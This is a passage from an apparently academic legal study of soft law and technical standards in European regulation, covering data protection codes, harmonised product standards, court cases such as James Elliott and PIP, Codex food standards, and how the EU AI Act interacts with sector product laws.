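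For EU police forces, a detailed binding law on the same subject has largely replaced the recommendation. The recommendation remained more useful in Council of Europe states outside the EU, such as Ukraine and Serbia. In 2008, in *S. and Marper v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights cited its principle on deletion when it held that Britain could not keep the DNA and fingerprints of unconvicted people indefinitely.

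Cannataci and Caruana wanted the Council of Europe to write a binding instrument for both police and intelligence agencies. The organisation responded at first with more guidance. It commissioned Beaman's *Draft Practical Guide Regulating the Use of Personal Data* (2015) to work on the problems their study had found.

### Did police practice change?

The best evidence comes from the same study. In 2011 the Council of Europe sent a long questionnaire to its 47 member states, and 30 replied. The researchers also interviewed officials in Germany, Italy, Malta and Britain, and concluded that most of the recommendation's provisions had led to or influenced national rules.

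Three states had copied into law the recommendation's wording, which let police collect sensitive data only if "absolutely necessary for the purposes of a particular inquiry". Cyprus adopted the recommendation through a circular from its chief of police in January 2007. In 15 of the 30 states, police had to consult the data protection authority before introducing automated methods that raised questions under the recommendation, and in five others they usually did so without being legally required to.

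Other similarities could have different causes, since states were also ratifying Convention 108 and following EU law. The countries that joined the EU in 2004 were under pressure to comply with the recommendation, and Cannataci and Caruana doubt that "soft law" is still the right term for it. Cyprus and Ireland, the two states they list as having no specific legislation on police data, were both outside the Schengen data exchange at the time. This is consistent with access to the data being the main incentive, although two countries are too few to prove it.

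There is much less evidence about what police officers did. The officials who answered could usually name the relevant law but often knew little about how the police applied it. More than half of the states could not say how often their police had held inaccurate, excessive or irrelevant data. Eight said it had never happened, which is hard to believe of any large filing system. Britain reported 42 cases since 2005, probably because it kept better records rather than because its policing was worse.

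The duty to tell people about secret data collection seems to have had the least effect. Ten states reported no cases of police telling someone about data they had secretly collected and kept, and most of the others had no information. Police in the ten states may have had nothing to disclose because they had deleted all such data, but the answers do not show whether they had.

In a rare documented case of change, Italy's data protection authority inspected the police's central data processing centre in 2005, found several security weaknesses and ordered improvements. However, the authority was enforcing binding Italian law, so the recommendation contributed at most indirectly. As with the FATF's standards on money laundering, there is good evidence of changes in law but little evidence about daily conduct.

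### Codes of conduct under EU law

The EU invited each industry to write its own code applying general data protection law to its sector and submit it for approval, rather than having government experts write the guidance. Article 27 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive told member states and the European Commission to encourage such codes. National authorities checked drafts for their own countries, and drafts for the whole EU went to the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities. EPIC's *Article 29 Working Party*, a page by an American privacy organisation, lists giving opinions on these codes among the group's tasks. In 2003 the group approved a code from the direct marketing federation FEDMA, one of the few to be approved.

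The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, sets out a fuller procedure in its chapter *Controller and processor*. An association representing firms or other bodies drafts a code that specifies how the GDPR applies to them and submits it to a national data protection authority. The authority approves the code if it contains sufficient safeguards. If the code covers data processing in several member states, the authority must first ask for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, the Working Party's successor. If the opinion is favourable, the Commission may declare the code generally valid throughout the EU.

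Somebody must also check that members follow the code. For private organisations, a monitoring body does this, and it needs expertise in the subject and accreditation from the data protection authority. It handles complaints and can suspend or exclude a member that breaks the rules. For example, the consultancy KPMG Advisory monitors the Polish Hospital Federation's code for health care providers, according to the European Data Protection Board's official register, *Codes of conduct*.

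An approved code fills in the details of the law with more authority than an ordinary guideline, because a regulator has confirmed that it fits the law. A hospital that follows the code can cite this as part of showing that it complies with the GDPR, and an authority must consider it when setting a fine. But following the code is not recognized as equivalent to complying with the GDPR, so the authority can still find that the hospital broke the law.

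Few industries have used the procedure. In August 2026, more than eight years after the GDPR began to apply, the European Data Protection Board's register had 39 entries, including both codes and the requirements that national authorities set for monitoring bodies. The EU-wide codes include two for cloud computing services, which the Belgian and French authorities approved in 2021.

The design of the procedure probably explains much of this. An association has to pay for the drafting, negotiate with at least one authority and find a monitoring body that its members are willing to fund. In return, the members get help proving compliance but no protection from enforcement. They also accept a second supervisor that can publicly exclude them. This may be worthwhile for cloud companies, whose business customers want reassurance about data protection, but a trade association of small shops has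 much less reason to try.

### What happened to the old opinions in 2018

Besides reviewing codes, the Article 29 Working Party published many opinions and guidelines from 1997 on how to interpret the 1995 directive. CIPIL's *Article 29 Working Party documents archive 1997 2018*, a Cambridge University database, lists them by year. They were only advisory, according to the European Commission's *Article 29 working party archives 1997*, but companies and regulators used them widely.

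On 25 May 2018 the GDPR replaced the directive, and the European Data Protection Board replaced the Working Party. On the same day, the board's *Endorsement 1/2018* (2018) took over 16 documents that the Working Party had prepared for the GDPR during the previous two years, on matters such as consent, fines and the reporting of data breaches. The endorsement did not mention the Working Party's earlier opinions, so it neither confirmed nor withdrew them.

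The GDPR replaced the directive that the older opinions had interpreted, and the board replaced the Working Party that had issued them. But the GDPR kept many of the directive's basic concepts, including most of its definition of personal data, so an opinion on one of those concepts could remain persuasive. The board itself cited the Working Party's 2014 opinion on legitimate interests in guidelines it issued in 2019. A company relying on an old opinion had to work out for itself whether the relevant rule had changed.

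The European Data Protection Board's *Endorsed WP29 Guidelines* marks six of the 16 endorsed documents, including those on consent and data breaches, as superseded by newer texts.

None of the 16 endorsed documents was written for a single sector. The Working Party had issued sector guidance before, such as its 2007 document on electronic health records. In June 2017 it had also adopted an opinion on data processing at work, which discussed employers' duties under both the old directive and the coming GDPR. The board did not endorse that opinion, though it was less than a year old. Employers could still consult it on questions such as monitoring staff email, but they could no longer be sure that the authorities supported it.

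## Product safety and food standards, 1985 to 2024: voluntary standards with legal effect

EU product law gives firms a stronger reason to follow voluntary texts than data protection law does, because a hospital that follows an approved data protection code gets no protection from enforcement. Under EU product law, if a manufacturer follows the right technical standard, national authorities must presume that its product meets the law, and the manufacturer can sell it in every member state. European governments agreed on this technique in 1985, and the AI Act uses it too. World trade law gives food standards a similar legal effect.

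### The New Approach

Until the mid-1980s, the European Community, the EU's predecessor, tried to remove trade barriers by writing technical detail into its laws. One 1978 directive dealt only with the driver's seat on tractors. Governments had to agree unanimously, so one objection could delay a law for years. In March 1985 a British minister, Paul Channon, told Parliament that progress had been "disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985).

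The Council's *Resolution on a new approach to technical harmonization and standards* (1985) changed the method two months later. Under this New Approach, legislators write only the essential requirements, the results a product must achieve to be safe, and private standards bodies supply the technical detail. The largest of these bodies, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), explains the reasoning in *The 'New Approach'*. The standards remain voluntary, but a product that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover (the "presumption of conformity"). A manufacturer that doesn't follow them must prove by other means that its product is safe.

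The EU revised the system in 2008 because its product laws had come to use different definitions and procedures. One of the 2008 acts supplies model clauses for legislators to copy into each new product law. The clauses set out the duties of manufacturers, importers and distributors, and a choice of procedures for conformity assessment, the check that a product meets legal requirements before sale. Manufacturers carry out this check themselves for many products. For riskier ones, they must hire a notified body, an organisation designated by a member state to do the check. If the product passes, the manufacturer puts the CE mark on it. The AI Act follows the same pattern for high-risk systems, from the essential requirements to the CE mark.

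### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

A 2012 regulation governs how a standard acquires legal effect:

1. The European Commission drafts a request that names the legal requirements to cover and sets a deadline. A committee of member states votes on it.
2. One or more of the three European standards bodies accept or refuse the request. They are CEN, its electrical counterpart CENELEC, and ETSI, which covers telecommunications.
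3. A technical committee writes the draft. At CEN and CENELEC, national standards bodies send the experts, many of whom work for companies in the industry.
4. The national bodies collect public comments and vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks whether the standard satisfies the request and the law.
6. If it does, the Commission publishes the standard's number and title in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

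A standard written at the Commission's request and cited in this way is a harmonised standard. A member state or the European Parliament can still object to it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

The process is slow, and the AI standards are also late. The Commission asked for a standard on crushed rock for construction in July 1998, CEN approved it in September 2002, and the citation followed in March 2003. That was quicker than today's average of six years, which the Commission hopes to cut to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The Commission's October 2026 proposal also clarifies when it may adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, as a fallback.

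### What a toymaker gains

The EU's 2009 toy safety directive requires that small children cannot swallow or inhale any part that comes off their toys, but it does not specify how firmly the eyes of a toddler's teddy bear must be attached. The harmonised standard EN 71-1 provides a test. A laboratory pulls on each eye with a force of up to 90 newtons, roughly the weight of nine kilograms. The bear fails if an eye comes off and fits entirely inside a small cylinder about as wide as a child's throat.

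If the company applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant hazards, it can assess the bear itself. It keeps a file of test results, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. No member state may then demand a different test for the eyes before the bear goes on sale.

If the company instead prefers a new way of fastening the eyes that the standard's test does not suit, or if no cited standard covers one of the bear's hazards, it must send a sample to a notified body with documents showing how the design meets the directive's requirements. The company pays for the body's examination of the bear and for a review of the certificate at least every five years. A large manufacturer can afford this, but a small one will probably choose an ordinary fastening.

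The advantage of following standards differs between product laws. Makers of most machines may assess their own products even if they depart from the standards, but they must then justify the design themselves. Makers of breast implants always need a notified body, whatever standards they follow. The presumption of conformity can also be rebutted, so authorities can order a teddy bear off the market if children choke on it, even if it passed every test.

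### How the courts changed the standing of standards

A dispute over a building in Dublin unsettled lawyers' long-held view of harmonised standards as private documents that were useful in law. The construction company James Elliott had built a youth centre in Ballymun on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. Cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable, and the repairs cost James Elliott €1.5 million. An Irish court found that the rock contained the mineral pyrite, which had caused the damage, and did not meet the Irish version of the harmonised standard, particularly on sulphur. Irish Asphalt appealed, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the EU court could interpret such a standard.

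The EU Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016) that it could interpret a harmonised standard cited by the Commission, because such a standard "forms part of EU law". A private organisation had written the text, but the Commission had requested it, monitored the drafting and decided whether to cite it. The standard also had legal effects, since products that met it were presumed to meet EU requirements and could circulate freely. Member states could not add further requirements, and Germany had lost a case in 2014 for doing so with construction products. The judges acknowledged that manufacturers could prove conformity in other ways, but they did not think this removed the standard's legal effects.

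The Court was more cautious about a standard's effect between buyer and seller. The presumption concerns access to the market, so it did not require the Irish courts to treat the rock as fit for purpose under sales law. The standard's test methods did not bind those courts either, so James Elliott could rely on tests of rock dug out of the finished building. A company that follows a harmonised standard may therefore sell its product across the EU and still lose a lawsuit brought by a customer whose floor has cracked.

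Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017), in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, wrote that the ruling had caused "a serious crisis of faith" in the idea that standards are not law. They reported that in July 2017 the European Parliament called for more control over standards. Others thought the alarm was exaggerated. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) argues that the ruling's phrase about EU law concerned only the Court's power to answer questions from national judges.

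This narrow reading is hard to reconcile with *Public.Resource.Org*, in which the Court of Justice derived a right of access to harmonised standards from a finding about its own jurisdiction. In 2018 two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused because the texts were under copyright, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2024). On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal, reasoning that these standards are part of EU law and that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

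The judges left the copyright question open, as CEN and CENELEC stressed in their response, *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024). Standards bodies fund their work by selling their texts, and Kanevskaia (2024), in *Is it really all about the money?*, expected the ruling to have profound consequences for their finances. In December 2024 the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, sued the Commission over the release of their texts. They argued that the Commission should have consulted them and assessed separately whether the public interest extended to international standards, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025).

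The Court of Justice extended the principle in April 2026, in a case involving a Dutch anti-smoking foundation that wanted filter cigarettes taken off the market. The standards in this case were compulsory, because EU law limits the cigarettes' tar and nicotine and requires manufacturers to measure both by ISO methods. A Rotterdam court had agreed with the foundation that the prescribed method does not adequately account for smokers covering part of the filter. According to the press release *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the Court of Justice held that individuals must have free access to such standards, at the EU's expense. But the foundation had seen the texts, so it could not insist on another method merely because the EU had never published them. The Commission's October 2026 proposal would create free online repositories for standards developed under EU law.

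### Breast implants: what the notified body did not check

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) obtained European certification for breast implants made with medical-grade silicone, but filled many of the implants it sold with cheaper industrial silicone. Several hundred thousand women around the world received PIP implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

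PIP chose and paid its notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system, the procedures PIP said it used to control production. Its auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008. They never examined PIP's business records, which might have shown purchases of industrial silicone, and they never had an implant tested.

Elisabeth Schmitt had PIP implants fitted in Germany in 2008 and removed in 2012. Bristows' *Case analysis Elisabeth Schmitt v TUV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* reports that, because PIP was insolvent, she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 and a declaration that it was liable for future losses. She claimed that surprise visits, product tests and checks of the accounts could have exposed the fraud.

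In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice ruled only partly in Schmitt's favour. It held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in their paper of the same name, point out that the Court recognised that the notified body's work was meant to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from it.

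National courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable, so women with the same implants and the same complaint had different rights depending on where they sued. A court in Toulon had found the company liable in 2013, while the German courts that had considered such claims rejected them, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's case in June 2017. In France, an appeal court overturned the Toulon judgment in 2015, but after further litigation a Paris court held in 2021 that the company had been negligent.

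PIP did not follow its own approved design, so the standards for implants were not at fault. The weakness was in the check, which relied on the manufacturer's documents and gave the manufacturer time to prepare. The Commission tried to fix this quickly with soft law, recommending in September 2013 that notified bodies make unannounced audits at least every third year. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which began to apply in 2021, made the recommendation binding in a weaker form, requiring an unannounced audit only once every five years.

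The 2017 regulation also requires notified bodies to test samples. National and Commission experts jointly assess the notified bodies before designation, and the riskiest implants get an extra review of their clinical evidence. Too few notified bodies met the stricter rules in time to recertify the devices already on sale, so in 2023 the EU gave many manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates. The regulation was meant to prevent another case like PIP, and stricter inspection probably makes one less likely, but it also delayed the regulation's full application.

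### Codex: the same technique in a treaty

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two United Nations agencies set up in 1963, writes international food standards on matters such as additives, drug residues and labels. Its members are governments, unlike CEN's, and its standards are voluntary. They became much more important in 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) began work. The WTO's agreement on health measures for food, animals and plants names Codex as the source of international food safety standards. States must base their rules on these standards unless they have a scientific justification for being stricter, and a rule that conforms to the standards is presumed lawful. This presumption resembles the one in EU product law, but it protects a government's regulation rather than a manufacturer's product.

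The first major test concerned beef. The European Community had banned domestic and imported meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. In 1995 Codex members voted 33 to 29, with seven abstentions, for standards that allowed five of the six hormones in dispute. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO, and a panel ruled against the Community in 1997. The panel read the duty to "base" rules on Codex standards as a duty to conform to them, and treated stricter protection as an exception that the Community had to justify.

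The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this reasoning in *EC – Hormones* in January 1998. It held that a rule can build on a standard without matching it, and that the panel's reading would in effect have made voluntary Codex standards binding. States have a right to choose a higher level of protection, so the complaining state must first show that something is wrong with the stricter rule. The Europeans still lost, because they had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. Their studies covered the cancer risk of hormones in general but included little on residues in meat. They kept the ban, and in 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to impose extra duties on European goods worth $116.8 million a year, and Canada on goods worth C$11.3 million. A 2009 settlement with the United States left the ban in place and gave hormone-free beef better access to the European market.

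The *EC – Sardines* dispute concerned a 1989 European regulation that reserved the word "sardines" on tins for *Sardina pilchardus*, a species found mainly in European and North African waters. Peru exported a related Pacific species, which the Codex standard allowed sellers to call sardines if they added a word or two, as in "Pacific sardines". The case fell under the WTO's agreement on technical rules, which requires states to base their rules on international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim.

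In 2002 the Appellate Body ruled for Peru, holding that a regulation that contradicted the Codex standard was not based on it. The EU argued that the standard did not qualify because Codex members had not adopted it by consensus, but the Appellate Body held that consensus was unnecessary. It required Peru to prove that the standard would be effective and appropriate for the EU's aims. Peru succeeded, partly because the evidence did not show that most European consumers associated "sardines" with only one species. The EU changed its labelling rule in 2003.

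Governments can therefore depart from Codex, but they need reasons that will satisfy WTO judges. This is a stricter version of the comply-or-explain rule for European bank supervisors, who only have to give their reasons. The two cases also show that the pressure to follow Codex has limits. The EU changed its fish-labelling rule, which was easy to do, but accepted years of trade penalties over hormones, where public opposition was strong.

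### Who settles questions of value?

The democratic objection to the EBA's guidelines applies to technical standards too, because even a measurement can involve a value judgment. The ISO method in the cigarette case helps decide which cigarettes stay on sale, and the Codex vote on hormones was partly about how much uncertainty about cancer risk people should accept. In 2012 Codex approved residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67, which suggests that members were not deciding on science alone.

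Critics also object to who takes part in private standards bodies. Euronews (2025) reported on a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying. The study found that corporate representatives made up 56% of the experts on the national AI standards committees in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. Companies can pay staff to attend meetings for years, which few charities can afford, but these figures do not prove that companies controlled the results.

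Some lawyers also object on constitutional grounds. They argue that harmonised standards come close to what the Court of Justice prohibited in *Meroni* (1958), when it barred European institutions from handing broad discretionary powers to private bodies. Defenders answer that the standards are voluntary and that the Commission keeps control through its request, its review and the decision to cite. In *James Elliott*, the Court relied on this control when it described the standard as part of EU law. The Commission likewise told Corporate Europe Observatory, in reply, that it would assess the AI standards and cite them only if they properly addressed its request.

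The first answer is weaker in practice than in law, as the toymaker's choice shows. A small firm has the right to depart from the standard, but can rarely afford to if it must then pay a notified body. The second answer depends on how thoroughly the Commission reviews the texts. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, examined this after a complainant demanded public minutes and better representation of society in AI standard-setting. She found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review meaningful, but asked for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, wants the Commission to replace its outside consultants with a permanent review team that has expertise in several fields. It also wants clearer requests for standards,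 so that standard-setters carry out political decisions rather than make them.

Legislators can make those decisions themselves. The toy safety directive sets how much lead a toy may release, and the standard only specifies how to measure it. The AI Act, by contrast, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee drafting the AI standards, said that standards bodies tend to focus on processes rather than outcomes. A company could therefore follow every required step, put the CE mark on its system and still sell one that discriminates.

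## How the AI Act of 2024 was fitted to existing sector rules

Smuha observed in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators around the world had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations on AI, while the EU chose binding rules in the AI Act. But the EU already had laws on lifts, toys, cars and medical devices, all of which can contain AI. The drafters had to decide whether the new requirements would apply alongside each of those laws or only through it.

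### The voluntary rules that came first

Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* summarises work by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University, who tried to count the voluntary rules on AI. They included texts that set expectations governments could not directly enforce, concerned the management of AI methods or uses, and had appeared by the end of 2019. They found 634 such programmes and labelled them with up to 107 variables and themes. About 90% dated from 2017 to 2019, and public bodies had created 36%.

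Most of the programmes were general. *Soft law 2.0*, another account of the same survey, counts 344 recommendations or strategies and 158 sets of principles, together 79% of the total. Only 23 were professional guidelines or codes of conduct, although some of the recommendations may also have addressed a single sector.

About 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation. Staff training, a budget or an internal committee counted, as did verification by an outside body, so the share with outside verification was probably lower. In *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, Gutierrez (2021) calls soft law's reliance on aligned incentives its most cited weakness.

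The 30% figure describes what the documents mention, not whether anyone followed them. A company that announced an ethics committee and never convened it would still count. The figure can also understate the pressure to comply, which often comes from outside the document, for example from research funders or bank supervisors. But most of the 158 sets of principles probably had no such pressure behind them, so the survey gave legislators a reasonable argument for binding rules.

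### Two routes to high-risk status

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Article 6 of the final 2024 text, which the Council of the EU published before the Act was adopted, sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk.

The first depends on the product. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

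The second route depends on the use. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Software that sorts job applications is high-risk for this reason, and so is the mortgage program. A provider can avoid the high-risk label by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document its reasoning and register the system. The exception does not cover systems that profile people.

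On the product route, sector law largely determines what the AI Act covers. If legislators stopped requiring outside assessment for some type of machine, the AI in it would no longer be high-risk on this route, even without an amendment to the Act. Risk categories can also differ between the two laws. A medical device that its own law treats as medium-risk may need an outside assessment, which is enough to make its AI high-risk under the Act.

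### The two lists in Annex I

Annex I divides the product laws into two sections. Section A lists 12 laws, which cover machinery, toys, recreational boats, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and laboratory diagnostics. These laws follow the same pattern as the AI Act, so the drafters could add the Act's requirements to them without creating a new procedure.

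Section B contains eight transport laws. They cover aviation security, motorcycles, tractors, ships' equipment, railways, motor vehicles (two laws) and civil aviation, which the annex includes only for drones. Under many of these laws, a public authority approves the product, often using detailed technical rules that governments have agreed internationally. According to the Act's recitals, the drafters did not want to interfere with these sectors' existing authorities and procedures.

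Article 2(2) therefore exempts high-risk AI in Section B products from nearly all of the Act. The AI in a car, for example, is classified as high-risk but is subject to almost none of the usual duties. Under the 2024 text, only the classification rule in Article 6(1), the amendments in Articles 102 to 109 and the review clause in Article 112 applied. A further article, on supervised testing schemes known as regulatory sandboxes, would apply once a sector's law had incorporated the Act's requirements.

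Articles 102 to 109 link the Act to the Section B laws. Each inserts a nearly identical sentence into one of them (six times for civil aviation). The sentence provides that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts detailed rules on AI safety components under that law. The wording resembles the duty in *Grimaldi*, where the Court of Justice told national judges to take recommendations into consideration. Although the Act is a binding regulation, its high-risk requirements have roughly the force of a recommendation here, and they are addressed to the Commission, not to manufacturers.

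These articles set no deadline for the Commission to write such rules. The Commission could also consider one of the Act's requirements and conclude that existing vehicle tests already cover it. Under Article 112(12), any later change to the AI Act that concerns Section B must in turn take account of each sector's own procedures and authorities.

### How a manufacturer combines two laws

For products in Section A, both laws apply in full, and several clauses limit the duplication:

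- *Article 8(2)* makes the provider responsible for meeting every applicable law, but lets it build the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation into the procedures that the product law already requires.
- *Article 9(10)* lets a provider that must already manage risks under another EU law combine the two processes.
- *Article 11(2)* calls for a single technical file covering both laws.
- *Article 17(3)* allows the same combination for quality management.
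- *Article 43(3)* merges the checks before sale. The provider follows the procedure in the product law, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements.

These clauses spare firms from duplicating paperwork, but they do not waive any requirement. A machine maker's existing risk analysis may not cover whether the training data represent the people who will use the machine. The maker still has to check this, but can document the check in the same file. For banks and insurers, the Act goes further in some respects by treating compliance with certain financial rules as meeting its own requirements.

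Article 43(3) also limits when some manufacturers can assess their own products. A toymaker can assess a toy itself if it follows harmonised standards for every hazard. If the toy has a high-risk AI component, the toymaker can still assess it only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If neither exists, the toymaker cannot assess the toy itself, even if it has followed every toy standard.

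### A lift and a car

Two imaginary products show how much depends on which section of Annex I covers a product. A lift company installs a camera with AI software that decides whether the doors may close. A carmaker sells a car whose AI software steers and brakes by itself on motorways. Both systems are safety components of products that someone other than the manufacturer must approve, so both are high-risk.

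| | Lift (Section A) | Car (Section B) |
|---|---|---|
| Sector law | Directive 2014/33 on lifts | Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144 on motor vehicles |
| Source of the AI requirements | The AI Act itself, together with the lift directive | Vehicle rules that the Commission adopts after taking the AI Act into account |
| Check before sale | A notified body for lifts examines compliance with both laws | A national approval authority decides, using tests by a designated technical service |
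| Proof of approval | One declaration and one CE mark covering both laws | A type-approval for the model and a certificate for each car |
| Supervision after sale | Normally the authority that supervises lifts, with powers under both laws | Vehicle authorities, under vehicle law |

The lift company counts as the provider of the AI system if it sells the system with the lift under its own name, even if another firm wrote the software. It must manage the risks, check the training data, keep technical records, make the system log events automatically, give instructions, allow for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and cybersecurity. It needs a written agreement with the software supplier to get the necessary information. The notified body then checks all this along with the brakes and cables.

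A notified body for lifts may not be used to assessing AI. An inspector who knows how to test a door lock may find it harder to judge whether a data set contains enough images of small children or wheelchair users. Under the 2024 text, the body could assess the AI requirements only if the authorities had checked certain aspects of its fitness against criteria in the AI Act when they designated it for lifts. The breast implant scandal showed how much can go wrong when a notified body relies on the manufacturer's documents.

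Article 10 of the Act nevertheless requires the lift company to examine its data for biases that could affect people's health and safety. The carmaker faces a similar danger, because its software might recognise some people on the road less reliably than others. But Article 10 does not apply to the carmaker, so it has to examine its data for such biases only if vehicle law requires it.

A public authority must approve a car model before the carmaker can sell it, while many Section A products reach the market on the manufacturer's own declaration. Vehicle authorities also have long experience of testing how cars behave on the road, so cars do not necessarily get an easier inspection overall. The gap is in requirements specific to AI, such as those on training data, and it lasts until the Commission or the legislature fills it.

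### Standards, codes and Commission guidelines

The Act provides for three kinds of soft law with very different legal effects. Harmonised standards have the strongest effect. Under Article 40, a high-risk system that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The Commission must request standards that are consistent with those already used for Annex I products, so that a lift company, for example, does not face conflicting standards.

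The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. It may do so if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, ignore part of the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It must also find that no suitable standard has been cited and that none is likely to be cited within a reasonable period. The missed deadlines met the first condition, but the second lets the Commission keep waiting. Once it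 cites a standard on the same subject, it must repeal its specifications. A provider that departs from the specifications has to justify its solution as at least equivalent.

The voluntary codes in Article 95 have much less force. They are meant to encourage providers of ordinary AI systems to adopt some of the requirements for high-risk ones. They can also cover matters that the Act leaves optional for every system, such as energy use, the diversity of development teams and the EU's earlier ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. A single company or an industry association can write such a code.

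The Article 95 codes should have clear objectives and indicators of progress, but no authority approves them and no accredited body monitors them. Unlike the GDPR's codes, they do not help a firm show compliance, so firms outside the high-risk category have little reason to adopt one beyond reputation or customer demand. The Commission must evaluate the codes' effect by August 2028.

Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the Act, including on the requirements for high-risk systems and, in detail, on how the Act relates to the Annex I laws and other EU law. The Commission has issued guidelines on the prohibited practices and on the definition of an AI system. The guidelines do not bind companies, but they have a small legal effect that a sector regulator's advice lacks, because Article 99 requires member states to take them into account when setting penalties and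 other enforcement measures.

### What remains for sector regulators

The Act contains no general rule on guidance from sector regulators. It neither withdraws the guidance that existed in 2024 nor obliges the Commission, courts or notified bodies to follow it. Article 2(9) preserves other EU laws on consumer protection and product safety, but does not cover guidance on those laws.

Regulators still have much to clarify because many of the Act's terms are open-ended. Accuracy must be "appropriate", the remaining risk must be "acceptable", and data must be "sufficiently representative". None of these phrases specifies how often a lift's camera may fail to detect a child's hand between the doors. A lift authority could fill in the general duty by proposing a figure and explaining how to test for it. The lift company would have good reason to read this guidance, since the same authority would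 normally supervise the lift under the AI Act.

The clauses on combined procedures give sector guidance a second way to influence how firms comply with the Act. If a manufacturer adds its AI documents to an existing file, the sector's established advice on such files will probably shape the AI part too. This can help a small firm that already knows the format, but it could also lead inspectors to treat a new kind of risk as a routine part of a familiar document.

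In Section B sectors, guidance could have more influence on the law. A vehicle regulator with a good test for AI steering can offer it to the Commission, which can make it part of a binding rule. Cars are not already subject to the full set of AI Act duties, so the regulator would not have to fit the test to them, although the Commission would have to consider them.

When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it must assess how far existing EU law already prevents the harm or gives people a remedy, so a strong sector law counts against adding the use. Guidance carries less weight here because the criteria do not mention it. An industry that wants to stay off the list therefore has a reason to prefer a binding law of its own.

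### Does product-safety law suit fundamental rights?

The Act applies the method of product law to harms that product law was not designed to prevent. A provider must identify risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights" and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. This process is familiar for physical hazards such as lift doors, but legal scholars have disputed whether it makes sense at all for discrimination in hiring.

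In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the Commission's first draft because they expected standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights to write the most important rules, and most providers to check their own compliance. Under the final text, providers still assess their own systems without a notified body in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment and credit. In the eighth, biometrics, a notified body must take part unless the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications.

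Another objection is that discrimination is harder to measure than physical injury. Engineers can agree on how hard a lift door may press against a passenger, because the injury is much the same in every building. Whether a hiring program discriminates depends on who applies, what the job needs and how the employer uses the score. Judges weigh such facts after hearing both sides, but a provider has to decide before sale how large a difference between groups is acceptable. The people who might miss out on a job because of that decision usually have no part in it.

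Critics also objected that the draft neglected the people affected by AI systems. Product law mainly creates duties between manufacturers and authorities, and in 2021 Karen Yeung and other scholars at the University of Birmingham complained that the draft gave individuals no means of redress. Legislators partly addressed this in the final Act. Under Article 85, anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on most Annex III systems, if other EU law does not already provide one. Some users of high-risk systems, including public bodies, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using them. But the Act does not itself give a rejected job applicant a claim for damages, and an authority need only take a complaint into account in its supervision.

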